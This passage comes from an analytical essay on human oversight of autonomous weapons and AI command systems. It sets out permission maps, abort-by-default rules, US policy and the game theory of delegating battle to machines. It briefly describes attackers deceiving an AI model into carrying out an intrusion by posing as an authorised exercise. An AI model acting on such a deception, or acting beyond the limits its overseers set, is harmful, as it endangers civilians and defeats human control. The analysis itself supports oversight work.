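Carey would therefore load the changes in a drone's permissions before launch. Staff divide the battlefield into cells. The commander decides how risky an attack in each cell would be for civilians and friendly troops and, for a fixed period, limits what a drone may do there by itself. Each type of drone also has a certified rating for how reliably it can carry out a given set of instructions. A highly rated drone may act alone in a cell where a lower-rated one needs a person's approval. When a drone crosses into another cell, or its clock reaches the end of a period, its permissions change without any message from outside.

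Commanders have long restricted firepower by place and time. They open and close "kill boxes", areas where aircraft may attack during a stated period, and they mark no-fire areas. Carey would have these measures also specify a level of autonomy.

A hypothetical drone carries two small bombs and has a certificate to attack tanks by itself where no civilians are present. It takes off at 14:05 with three cells in its memory. At 14:13, jamming cuts its radio link and satellite navigation.

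| Time | Cell and limit | What the camera picks up | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:09 | Village: a person approves each attack | An armoured vehicle beside a barn | The supervisor notices people in the yard and refuses |
| 14:15 | Friendly platoon: no attacks | A tank | The drone flies on |
| 14:19 | Enemy ground: attacks on tanks from 14:20 to 15:00 | A tank entering a wood | The drone may only watch, and loses it |
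| 14:31 | Enemy ground, period open | A second tank | The drone attacks |
| 14:50 | Enemy ground, period open | A third tank | The drone no longer knows its position well enough, and does not attack |

The last row depends on drift. Without satellite signals, the drone has to estimate its position from its own motion, and the error grows. Suppose it grows by 15 metres a minute, and staff tolerate an error of 500 metres in this cell. The drone may then act alone for 500 ÷ 15, or about 33 minutes, after the jamming starts, until 14:46. Engineers can measure drift beforehand, so Carey would take it into account at certification.

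The drone stayed within every limit drawn on the map, even though nobody could contact it after 14:13. The loss of contact also meant that nobody could have stopped the attack at 14:31. The supervisor was in the loop over the village but not over enemy ground. The safety of any civilians near the second tank depended on the commander's judgment, made before take-off, that there were none.

At 15:00 the drone drops to its most restrictive mode until someone loads a new permission. Every boundary on the map is labelled with the name of the person who drew it, a rating, and start and expiry times. If the second tank was in fact a tractor, investigators can ask whether the commander classified the cell correctly and whether the drone should have been certified.

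A map and a clock are enough to enforce limits on where and when a drone attacks, even if the AI aboard is unreliable. But a limit on what it attacks, such as "tanks only", depends on the software that identifies targets in the drone's images, so it is no more reliable than that software.

### When the map goes out of date

A commander may mark a cell as empty at noon, and families going home may cross it at three o'clock. Carey's safeguard is to give each permission an expiry time, so that somebody has to check the cell again when the permission runs out. It is hard to decide how long each permission should last.

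Say that the 400 robots have 50 cells in which they may attack without approval, and that civilians enter any given cell once in ten hours on average. If nobody notices them and they stay, the chance that a cell is no longer empty after t hours is

1 − e^(−t/10).

Someone also has to renew each cell when its period ends. The table is calculated as if the three supervisors spend all of their combined 180 minutes an hour on this.

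| Length of each period | Renewals per hour | Minutes for each renewal | Cells of the 50 no longer empty at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | 75 | 2.4 | 3 |
| 2 hours | 25 | 7.2 | 9 |
| 6 hours | 8 | 22 | 23 |

Periods of 40 minutes keep the map fairly accurate, but they require supervisors to make 75 decisions an hour, more than the 60 attacks the software proposes. The supervisors would soon sign maps as hastily as Carey says operators now sign attacks. With six-hour periods, they could think properly about each cell, but nearly half the map would be wrong by the end of each period.

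Carey admits that keeping the map right as the battle moves "is the real work". He points out that military staffs already collect the information it needs, and that a commander can make the cells large and few enough to review carefully. He also expects AI to become better than people at classifying cells, and would welcome maps drafted by software as long as people make the decisions. Such drafts would help if the software pointed to the few cells where something had changed, but much less if officers got used to accepting them unread.

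It is better to use such permissions mainly where little changes, such as the open sea or land that civilians left months ago. If civilians enter a cell once in a thousand hours, fewer than one cell in a hundred changes during a six-hour period. Carey would go much further and let a drone with a high enough rating choose its own targets even in a cell with a hospital. The ICRC would forbid this because civilians are present.

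### When the supervisor's answer comes too late

While the link works, a supervisor can call off an attack, but only if the order arrives in time. Let a be the time a picture takes to reach the supervisor, s the time the supervisor needs to decide, b the time the answer takes to travel back, and w the time left before nobody can stop the attack. The supervisor has a real veto only if

a + s + b < w.

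If w is 20 seconds and the signal takes two seconds each way, a supervisor who decides in 12 seconds can stop the attack, but one who takes 25 seconds can't.

Burak Oktenli, who studies authority over autonomous systems, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that if a machine acts by default and finishes before anyone could intervene, it has in practice acted without authority. He would instead require the system to wait for a fixed time before a high-stakes action and abort if no authorisation arrived. A slow supervisor or a broken radio link would then prevent the attack instead of permitting it.

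How much a machine may do by itself would depend on the stakes. It could move or collect more sensor data without permission, but a person would have to approve a strike that risks irreversible harm, such as an attack near protected civilian infrastructure. The system would also hand a decision to a person when it had less reason to trust its inputs, or when its proposed action didn't match its own assessment. The operator would see one of four outcomes: act, hand to a human, hold or abort.

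Oktenli's rule may differ less from approving every attack than it first seems. Killing a tank crew is irreversible harm on any ordinary reading. If the rule covers it, the drone at 14:31 would have held its fire, received no message and left the tank alone. The commander therefore still has to decide what counts as high stakes, which takes the same knowledge of places and people as drawing Carey's map.

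Oktenli would also keep the AI from deciding whether it has permission. He cites a cyberattack that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025. State-linked attackers convinced a model that it was taking part in an authorised defensive exercise, and it carried out most of an intrusion against about thirty organisations. An enemy might similarly deceive a battlefield model. A separate mechanism, preferably tied to hardware outside the AI's control, should therefore check for permission at the moment of action.

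On a drone, that mechanism could be a lock on the weapon. The AI command system proposes a strike, and the lock opens only if it has received a person's approval for that target or if the map allows the attack without approval. A log of the proposals and the lock's responses would let investigators reconstruct what happened. The mechanism doesn't depend on anyone understanding how the AI works, which matters to units that receive systems they did not build and can't fully inspect.

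Stopping when nobody answers suits an attack much better than a defence. If a missile is flying towards a warship, waiting for authorisation may lose the ship, so a captain may reasonably set Aegis to fire when nobody answers. The rule also gives an enemy a reason to jam communications, because enough jamming would stop the machines from attacking. Oktenli says he does not want to slow machines to human speed, and argues that commanders will use autonomous systems more boldly if they can limit what those systems do. This is plausible for scouting and moving, but a strike that waits for a person's approval is still limited to human speed.

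### Orders to a machine subordinate

Others would treat the machine more like a subordinate officer. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual standard of meaningful human control assumes machines with little autonomy and people who manage them closely. They expect the human role to move from control to command as robots become more capable. They use Australian military doctrine, which describes control as a fairly narrow authority over how subordinates carry out orders. A commander holds responsibility, authority and accountability, makes decisions, and leads.

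Their model is mission command, which goes back to the Prussian army of about 150 years ago and is now NATO's overarching philosophy of command. The commander states the intent, sets the acceptable risk, gives each subordinate a role, and then follows how things develop. The order at the river is a mission order of this kind.

Mission command is almost the opposite of Oktenli's answer to a failed link. A commander states the intent so that subordinates can continue without further orders, and a machine that followed this model would carry on within its constraints. The order would remain as a record of what the commander wanted, but to reconstruct what went wrong, investigators would also need the software's translation of the order, including where the software drew the edge of the village.

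The comparison with officers has limits, as Hepworth and colleagues recognise. They assess whether a machine can meet the principles of mission command, which include mutual trust, shared understanding and disciplined initiative, and for several of them their answer is "Yes and No". A lieutenant who finds the road full of families knows that an order to stop all vehicles no longer makes sense, but software may simply classify the vehicles and continue. The constraints on a machine must therefore cover situations that a commander could leave to a lieutenant's common sense, and if they are loose, control of the battle passes to the machine.

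In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) of the US National Defense University propose building more human involvement into operations. They argue that the danger comes less from autonomy itself than from people becoming passive. Their model, Synthesized Command and Control, covers five levels of autonomy, from software that gathers data and makes recommendations to systems that adapt and direct themselves. Commanders would adjust the level to the mission and its risks. For systems that carry out tasks within set limits, the researchers consider watching a screen insufficient and want scheduled reviews and fixed points at which people intervene.

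The system would have to stop for a person's decision at defined thresholds of escalation. People could examine how it reached its output, and a log would preserve its decisions for auditors. A month later, *Synthesized Command & Control* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) put more weight on building the commander's intent and constraints into the system, where they would apply continuously. The April article leaves open where the thresholds should lie and what a robot should do if it reaches one without a radio link. Under Oktenli's rule, the robot would abort in that situation.

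### Harmless steps that add up

Limits on single actions can miss harm that comes from several actions together. Oktenli gives this as one reason for worry, since a system may make hundreds of small decisions a minute and each may look acceptable.

Suppose the AI command system parks ground robots across two of the three roads out of a valley to stop enemy trucks. Each robot has permission to drive to its position. Families in cars turn around and take the third road, which runs through a map cell that a commander marked as empty of civilians an hour earlier. A relay drone then makes a routine trip to recharge, and the supervisors lose their view of that road. Every step stayed within its limits, but together they sent civilians into an area where drones may bomb a tank without asking a human, even if a family is driving behind it.

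Oktenli's rule would require approval for the bombing if the system had data on the cars, but nothing in this chain of events would provide it. His remedies apply at the moment of action and would not have stopped the roadblocks. Checkpoints like those of Annett and Giordano could stop them if the commander defined the checkpoints by the combined effect of the plan. For example, the system might need a person's approval before it closed more than one road out of an inhabited area, or before it left supervisors without a view of any cell open to attack.

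Such rules catch only the combinations that somebody has thought of. Supervisors could also review the whole plan every fifteen minutes, with a forecast of where people and vehicles will be by the next review. That is far easier than reading 32 routine orders a minute, though it depends on an accurate forecast. All-human staffs can make the same mistake when one officer closes a road and another opens an area to attack, and neither knows what the other has done. A central AI command system holds both decisions in one place, where another program could check them against each other. This advantage is largely lost when the plan is spread across many vehicles.

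### What United States policy requires

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 already permits most of these designs. It requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to allow "commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over ...". Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and the department reissued it in January 2023.

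Even officers have misread this policy. In 2021 a colonel in the Pentagon's counter-drone office said it required a human in the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS, calls him "simply wrong". The US government said in 2018 that "appropriate" is a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. People have to judge how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and a commander can do that before launch.

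Other clauses resemble Carey's map and Oktenli's default. Tests must show that a weapon completes its attacks within a time and an area that match the intentions of its commander and operators. A weapon that can't do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input" before continuing. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, reported that people who authorise or operate such weapons must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war. Senior officials must also approve many weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive this review if there is an urgent military need.

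It is hard to tell how strictly the department applies all this. It has said little about particular weapons in the review process, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Human Rights Watch (2023) called the reissued directive an "inadequate response" to the ethical, legal and security risks. The directive exempts unarmed vehicles and systems that are not weapons, so it may not cover the robots that blocked the two roads, if they carried no weapons, or perhaps the software that sent them there.

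The directive's wording may already have changed. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered annual reviews after that, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. The update was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the memorandum as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI mandate* notes that the administration also wanted to preserve the chain of command. Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum, concerned that a hurried revision could shorten testing and curtail the judgment of commanders and operators. The 90 days ended on 3 September, but it is unclear whether the department has replaced the 2023 text.

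Congress may put the directive's central phrase into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence act would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Systems would also have to be designed and employed so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) also quotes a proposed ban on using AI or autonomous technology to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment".

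NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* objects that the bill doesn't spell out what this judgment would look like. The bill is more specific about equipment. Systems would have to let human operators supervise them, give those operators adequate monitoring data and a way to intervene or end the action, and include fail-safes that enable manual control. They would also have to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. Carey's map would need an addition to meet this last requirement, because it records who opened a cell to attack but not why the software chose a particular vehicle. The clause on manual control is harder to reconcile with the drone at 14:31, which no operator could reach. The department might argue that the fail-safe only has to work while the link is working.

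The draft would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could show how often limits fail in use. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that weapons work against enemies who adapt, but the Arms Control Association notes that this year's budget request would cut the office's funding by two thirds. The draft bans the use of AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but does not ban its use in choosing targets.

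None of this is law yet. The committee approved its bill by 18 votes to 9 in June, but a motion to bring it to the Senate floor failed on 14 July, with 50 votes of the 60 it needed and 46 against. The House passed its own version by 216 to 212 on 22 July. In mid-November, staff of the two armed services committees were negotiating a compromise, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports that Senator Tim Kaine, a member of the Senate committee, expected Congress to settle the act together with defence spending.

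If no final act becomes law before 3 January 2027, both bills expire and a new Congress with Democratic majorities in both houses starts again. Jack Reed, whose bill supplied most of the committee's language on autonomy, is in line to chair the committee.

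## The case for leaving the conduct of battle to machines

In a third view, people would set the aims of a battle and leave the rest to the AI command system. The commander of the 400 robots might tell it to hold the river until Friday, keep out of the villages and lose no more than a hundred machines. The system would choose a course of action (a plan for reaching the aim, chosen after comparing it with others), carry it out and change it whenever the enemy did something new. Nobody would approve the 60 attacks an hour or stand by to stop them. People would become involved again when the commander wanted to change the aim or stop fighting.

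The idea predates the drones that might carry it out. In *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking* (2001), the retired US Army colonel Thomas Adams expected weapons that would be "too fast, too small, too numerous" and would make battle too complex for people to direct. In a 2017 article, John Allen, a retired Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, the founder of the AI company SparkCognition, called such fighting "hyperwar". C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017) describes their article as a series of scenes in which swarms fight without waiting for human decisions.

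In *When machines will do the planning, executing, and adapting*, Husain and Allen define hyperwar as conflict in which people have almost no part in the "OODA loop", a model from the US Air Force colonel John Boyd. In this loop, a fighter observes, orients (makes sense of its observations), decides and acts, and then begins again. A side that gets through the loop faster can act again before its opponent has answered the last move. Husain and Allen expect people to give broad instructions and machines to make thousands of decisions without further guidance.

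### More decisions than a staff can make

A small force can beat a larger one if it is stronger in one place for a short time. Suppose an enemy has spread 1,000 robots evenly over ten river crossings. A force of 400 robots could gather at one crossing, outnumber the 100 defenders four to one, and scatter before help arrived. To do this, someone has to work out how quickly the other nine groups could send help, which of the 400 have enough battery to reach the crossing, and when each must set off so that they all arrive together.

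There are 10^400 ways to assign 400 robots to ten crossings. Neither a person nor a computer can check them all, but a computer using a method like the auction at the river can quickly find a good plan, and another when something changes. Husain, in *AI is Shaping the Future of War*, suggests that software could divide the battlefield into cells of space and time, compare the two sides' strength in each, and look for the smallest force that could win there with the fewest losses. He argues that no human commander could keep up with thousands of these comparisons, and he is surely right.

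People could leave the 1,940 orders to look, move and recharge to the software and still decide whether to attack the crossing. One judgment could cover every strike there, so the plan would have to pause for a human decision once instead of forty times. Even one pause might be too long if the opening lasts only a minute, so the argument for full delegation depends more on speed than on the number of robots.

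Husain also cites a 2020 DARPA contest in which an AI program beat a human pilot in simulated F-16s. He admits that people have questioned whether the rules were fair. Even if they were, a duel mainly tests flying. It has one opponent and no civilians, and the software doesn't have to decide where to fight or when to stop.

### A supervisor who only adds delay

Supporters of delegation can point to supervisors who had a veto and did not use it. *In the Loop?* (Singer, 2009) describes how the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system was in its least autonomous mode, and the crew had to authorise the shot. In Singer's account, the system displayed the airliner with a symbol that made it look like an F-14 fighter, while other data showed a civilian aircraft. None of the 18 sailors and officers in the command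 crew challenged the symbol.

American Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft in much the same way in 2003, when their crews had seconds to decide. Adams had already described the person in the loop as a supervisor who serves as a fail-safe if the system malfunctions. If that person always agrees with the machine, waiting for approval delays the force without changing any decision, and the radio link gives the enemy something to jam. Carey's complaint about people signing off on machine judgments leads naturally to this conclusion, though he would keep people in charge of the map.

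But removing the crew would not have saved the airliner. If the system had also mistaken it for a fighter, the system would still have fired, probably sooner. The two incidents show that a hurried veto can fail. To show that a force does better without a veto, advocates of removing it would need to compare the mistakes supervisors catch with the targets that escape while they decide.

Suppose six of the 60 attacks proposed each hour are mistakes. The supervisors catch only one of the six, and the delay lets ten real targets get away. Their veto is still worth having if the attack they stopped would have done more harm than losing the ten targets. That would be true if the attack had been aimed at a bus full of families, but not if it had been aimed at an empty decoy truck.

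### Machines that feel no fear or anger

Arkin, who proposed the "ethical governor", makes the moral case for removing people from some decisions. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he argues that robots may eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it cannot clearly identify a target. It can combine information from more sensors than a person could follow. It feels no fear or anger, and it could report crimes by the soldiers beside it.

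He supports his low opinion of human conduct with a US Army survey of soldiers and Marines in Iraq, published in 2006. About 10 percent said they had mistreated civilians by damaging property or hitting or kicking someone unnecessarily. Only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of Marines agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect, and only 55 percent of soldiers and 40 percent of Marines agreed that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent civilian. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have mistreated civilians.

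These troubling figures come from troops who patrolled streets and lost friends, whereas the three supervisors of the 400 robots sit at screens in much less danger. Asaro made this point in reply to Arkin. Arkin also worries that people who kill from far away may stop thinking of the dead as human beings, though a machine would not think of them as human beings in the first place.

Arkin and Singer also disagree about what caused the *Vincennes* disaster, in which 290 people died. Singer attributes it to the crew's trust in a computer that had mislabelled the airliner. Arkin thinks that people under stress fitted new information to what they already expected. On his account, software without such expectations might have recognised the airliner from the same data. Whether the disaster is an argument for or against letting machines decide therefore depends on whether the mistake began with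 the crew or the computer.

*In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* restates Arkin's standard as doing better than the average human soldier, not as perfection. That is a low bar for software that commands a whole force. A soldier who mistakes a tractor for a rocket launcher may attack one tractor, while the same error in the software could send 300 aerial robots to attack every tractor in the valley. An army could also combine people and software, so the machine should have to do better than a trained supervisor with good software, not just a frightened soldier alone.

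Arkin himself thinks, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, that machines can reach the standard, "but not soon and not easily". They would first have to distinguish fighters from civilians and recognise people who are wounded or surrendering. He wants robots to work alongside soldiers in narrow, well-understood situations. He opposes an immediate ban but supports a moratorium until the technology meets international standards. Image recognition has improved a great deal since he wrote this in 2013, but that doesn't settle cases like the ICRC's example of a soldier laying down a rifle.

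Some philosophers defend autonomous weapons more broadly. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) argue that just war theory can permit them, and don't rest their case on the total number of lives saved. Writing alone, Müller (2016) goes further in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*. However, both papers concern lethal weapons, and someone could accept all their arguments and still want a person to direct the battle.

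### Advocates and forecasters

Many of the people quoted in support of hyperwar expect it but do not want it. Adams thought new technology was leading armies to "a place where we may not want to go". Paul Scharre, executive vice president of CNAS, a Washington research institute, gives a similar warning in the institute's *Paul Scharre on How AI Could Transform the Nature of War* (2025). He thinks armed forces are "hurtling toward a 'battlefield singularity'", a point at which people can no longer keep up with the speed and complexity of fighting.

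Husain is much closer to an advocate. He was convinced that AI would win in the end, and asked in 2021, "why aren't we moving faster to embrace the inevitable?" He ran a company that sells AI and had a joint venture with Boeing, so he stood to gain if armed forces agreed with him. His technical arguments may still be right, but his confidence is weak evidence for them.

Earlier forecasts of this kind were premature. Singer describes a 2005 US Joint Forces Command report, *Unmanned Effects: Taking the Human Out of the Loop*, which expected autonomous robots to be the norm on the battlefield within 20 years. Those 20 years have passed and robots are now common in war, but armies have not publicly handed the conduct of a battle to software. Herr (2015), in *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?*, notes that analysts in the 1960s were already predicting a much smaller role for human performance,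 and calls such predictions exaggerated.

Feldman, Dant and Dreany (2024) report in *War Elephants* that Ukraine fielded AI-enhanced drones that could operate without human supervision when Russia jammed their signals. Jamming is a strong practical reason to let a drone operate on its own, but a much weaker reason to let software decide which villages to fight over, because a commander can decide that before the link fails.

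The Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for its autonomous warfare group in the 2027 fiscal year, up from $225 million, according to The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon's $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare*. This opinion article warns against entering an age of intelligent swarms with an expensive crewed fleet, but argues that autonomy should improve human judgment, not replace it. When Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, he said that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", as The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports. His remark was about how the Pentagon supports its forces and did not address who should approve an attack.

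Kathleen Hicks, deputy defense secretary until January 2025, sounded much firmer when she said, "There is always a human responsible for the use of force." War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, takes the passage as a commitment to keep a human in the loop. But her sentence is also compatible with hyperwar, because a commander who only sets the aims could accept responsibility for what the machines do.

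### Machine command in Chinese military writing

Chinese officers and scholars discuss the same prospect under the name "intelligent warfare", which Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021) describe as the Chinese military's idea of a future battlefield dominated by AI and autonomy. CNAS (2017), summarizing Elsa Kania's research, reports that some Chinese military thinkers even expect a "singularity" at which human thought can no longer keep pace with combat. In *Battlefield Singularity*, Kania (2017) thought China might be less reluctant to take people out of the loop if doing so gave it an advantage.

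She also found that these thinkers value cooperation between people and machines, which other Chinese theorists treat as central. According to CSBA's *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, those theorists expect the side that better combines human creativity with the calculating power of machines to win. If they are right, an army that removed its people would give up part of its advantage.

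Scientists at the Joint Operations College of China's National Defence University built an AI commander that leads forces in virtual wars, Chen reports in *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander*. They modelled it on human commanders, including their experience, habits of thought, personality and weaknesses. China forbids AI to lead its armed forces, and the scientists keep the program inside a laboratory.

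An AI with a general's weaknesses could be very useful in a wargame, though it would be an odd replacement for the general. The same university has worked on AI for wargaming under Major General Hu Xiaofeng. Jamestown Foundation's *Learning Without Fighting* explains that a more intelligent simulated enemy could improve both training and assessments of a powerful opponent. The AI commander may have a similar purpose.

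Other Chinese systems are closer to practical use. Defense One (2025) describes Aiwu LLM+, which a police engineering university developed to help plan tasks within command systems, and War Skull, a wargaming program that can adapt its strategy to different opponents. War Skull may not cope with the unpredictability of real combat. These projects show serious interest in machine planning, but not that China has decided to let machines conduct a battle. An American planner who fears that it will may want the United States to do so first.

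### The competition argument as a game

Husain thinks an AI-controlled force could leave a slower enemy unable to respond. If he is right, even a government that would prefer to keep decisions with humans may feel forced to hand them to AI. That conclusion also depends on other assumptions, which a small game illustrates.

Two sides, Blue and Red, each choose whether to wait for people to make decisions or delegate the fighting to machines. If only one side delegates, it gains 5 from acting faster and the other loses 5. If both delegate, neither gains an advantage. A side that delegates also suffers the consequences of its machines' errors, such as dead civilians, attacks on its own troops or an escalation nobody wanted. The numbers are invented, and each pair gives Blue's result first.

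| Blue | Red | Errors cost 2 | Errors cost 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | Waits | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Delegates | Waits | 3, −5 | −3, −5 |
| Waits | Delegates | −5, 3 | −5, −3 |
| Delegates | Delegates | −2, −2 | −8, −8 |

When errors lower a side's payoff by 2, Blue does better by delegating whatever Red does. It gets 3 instead of 0 if Red waits, and −2 instead of −5 if Red delegates. Red faces the same choice, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides delegate and get −2, although each would get 0 if both waited.

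When errors cost 8, Blue should wait even if Red delegates, because losing 5 is better than losing 8. If g is the military advantage from delegating and c is the cost of errors, delegation pays only if

g > c.

Speed alone does not make g large. If Blue's software attacks anything with a tube on its roof, Red can fasten drainpipes to old tractors, and Blue will quickly use up its warheads. Feldman and colleagues recall that the defenders of Megara, a Greek city under siege in 266 BC, covered pigs in tar, set them alight and drove them among the attackers' war elephants. The elephants had never met anything like this and fled. An enemy will look for situations the machine has not learned to handle, and a faster machine may react badly before anyone notices.

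Command also requires more understanding than a duel does. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) argues that AI can't reliably replace people at interpreting the strategic situation, and that wider use of AI makes the human role more important. A force might therefore gain a lot by letting software steer its drones around missiles, but lose by letting it decide which town to attack.

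Whether the inequality holds can depend on the task. For a warship under missile attack, g is large, and a mistaken shot over open sea may do little harm. In a search for soldiers in a town, c is much higher. Singer describes a 2006 Pentagon study that suggested letting robots destroy weapons on their own but not attack suspected fighters. Such a rule is meant to delegate decisions where errors do less harm, although it would still put a tank's crew at risk.

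A government may also ignore some of the harm caused by errors. Suppose errors do 8 units of harm, 6 of them to civilians in another country. Red counts only the 2 units it suffers itself and will delegate, while Blue, which counts all 8, will wait and lose 5. The competition argument is most troubling in this case, because the less scrupulous side gains. But if the war threatens Blue's survival, and it would lose 20 instead of 5 by defending itself slowly, even a government that cares about every civilian may decide to delegate.

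Feldman and colleagues want to keep much of the speed without giving machines full control. They propose that trained operators watch how the whole force behaves, as a rider watched an elephant, instead of approving each action. If the swarm began to lose contact or act erratically, its weapons should disengage. This could lower c without greatly reducing g, provided someone can still recognise the trouble and the order to disengage gets through.

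Verified restraint offers another way out. Suppose errors cost 2, the results in the table are for one month, and the war lasts ten months. Both sides agree to wait, but Red secretly delegates. After n months Blue finds out and does the same. Red's total is then

3n − 2(10 − n) = 5n − 20.

Red would have ended up with 0 by keeping the agreement, so it gains from cheating only if the cheating stays hidden for more than four months. If Blue discovers it after two months, Red ends up with −10. Inspections could therefore make restraint the better choice, even though delegation is advantageous in any single month. Inspections would not help if Red could win the war in the first month.

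Governments are far from such an agreement. The Cipher Brief reports that 156 countries supported a United Nations resolution expressing concern about an arms race in autonomous weapons. The United States did not support it, citing its need to stay ahead of China and Russia. Husain doubts that anyone could enforce a ban, because AI is not a large physical object that inspectors can easily find and monitor.

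Human approval is especially hard to verify, since the same robots may need only a change of settings to stop waiting for it. Their speed would give some clue, because if a force keeps hitting new targets within two seconds of their appearance, nobody is considering each strike. A delay of a minute would be inconclusive, since a careful supervisor, a careless one or a timer could produce it.

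## Whether combat leaves time and a radio link for human approval

Husain argues that people decide too slowly for a battle between machines, and Carey argues that jamming cuts the radio link needed for human approval. Either problem can arise without the other. A ship's captain may have a perfect connection to the ship's weapons but only seconds to use them. A drone operator may have all afternoon to study a parked truck, then lose contact as the drone dives.

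### How long each decision can wait

Take a missile flying towards a warship at 270 metres a second, about four fifths of the speed of sound. If the ship detects it 25 kilometres away, the missile will arrive in

25,000 ÷ 270 ≈ 93 seconds.

The crew can't use all of this time. Suppose the ship's computers need 15 seconds to identify the missile, and the captain wants to destroy it at least five kilometres away. The missile reaches that point after 74 seconds. An interceptor flying at 900 metres a second needs about six seconds to get there, so someone has to decide within roughly 53 seconds of the identification. A trained crew can do that, but if the missile flew three times as fast, they would have about four seconds.

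An attack drone is much slower. At 25 metres a second, a drone that loses its radio link 500 metres from the target flies alone for 20 seconds. Nobody can call it off during that time, so the decision to attack is 20 seconds old when the drone hits. But the person who chose the target may have watched it for ten minutes before deciding.

All the times in this table are illustrations.

| Decision | What sets the deadline | Time for a person |
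|---|---|---|
| Fire at a missile flying at 810 metres a second | Last useful moment to launch an interceptor | 4 seconds |
| Call off a drone 500 metres from its target, with a working link | Impact | Under 20 seconds |
| Fire at a missile flying at 270 metres a second | Last useful moment to launch an interceptor | 53 seconds |
| Approve an attack on a parked truck | The battery of the circling drone | 10 minutes |
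| Send ground robots into a valley three kilometres away | Their arrival at walking pace | About half an hour |
| Choose which river crossing to attack tomorrow | The start of the attack | Hours |

Attackers, unlike defenders, can usually choose when to strike, which leaves time for human approval. The main exception is when the target is moving. According to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, which draws on CSIS research, Ukrainian software now recognises targets from about one kilometre away in combat. A drone covers that distance in 40 seconds, and a supervisor has little longer than that to decide if a tank will be back under the trees within a minute.

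Husain could answer that an opening that lasts a minute can decide a battle. A commander can partly prepare for this by making a conditional decision the night before, such as to attack the northern crossing if fewer than 20 robots are guarding it at dawn. The software can then act within seconds on a judgment that took a person an hour. This works only for openings that someone foresaw, but a commander who has spent the evening studying ten crossings can foresee quite a few of them.

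### Radio inside the kill zone

In Ukraine, jamming is a constant problem in what soldiers call the kill zone, the strip along the front where drones from both sides hunt anything that moves. The zone was three to five kilometres deep in 2023 and 2024 and has since grown many times over, according to a Ukrainian drone officer in Euromaidan Press' *Storm a treeline?*. Ukraine expanded a programme at the end of 2024 that aimed to extend the zone from 10 to 15 kilometres beyond the enemy's forward troops, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia's Drone Line Experiment* (2026).

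By May 2026 Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, put the depth of the exclusion zone at 25 kilometres on each side of the front, according to LB.ua's *A 25-km exclusion zone on both sides* (2026). Carey's article for the Lieber Institute cites estimates of 15 to 20 kilometres. Drones cause 75 to 85 percent of the casualties in the zone, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*.

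A drone flying at 25 metres a second takes nearly 17 minutes to cross 25 kilometres. A person therefore has plenty of time to think before it attacks a target at the far edge of the zone, as long as the signal lasts.

A Ukrainian officer with the call sign "Secret" compares a drone pilot's signal to a song from a loudspeaker in The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*. The simplest way to jam it is with a bigger loudspeaker, but the drone might still pick out the words. If the song is by Eminem, playing another rapper who speaks at the same speed works better. A jammer can also send false commands. For a while, Secret's unit used one that made a drone disconnect from its pilot and fall to the ground.

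Depending on their programming, some jammed drones fly on and others turn back to the last place where they had a stable signal. When a drone turns back, Secret's soldiers switch the jammer off, then switch it on again when the drone advances, repeating this until it runs out of fuel.

Jamming doesn't work everywhere or for long. Secret says his unit can lose the ability to bring down a type of drone overnight when Russian engineers change its software or hardware. Pilots on both sides have moved their video to higher frequencies, some of which his equipment can't reach. Carey is right that nobody should build a force that needs an unbroken radio link to every drone. But people can still reach their drones some of the time, and they often need to do so only before the drone begins its final approach.

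### A person chooses and the software finishes

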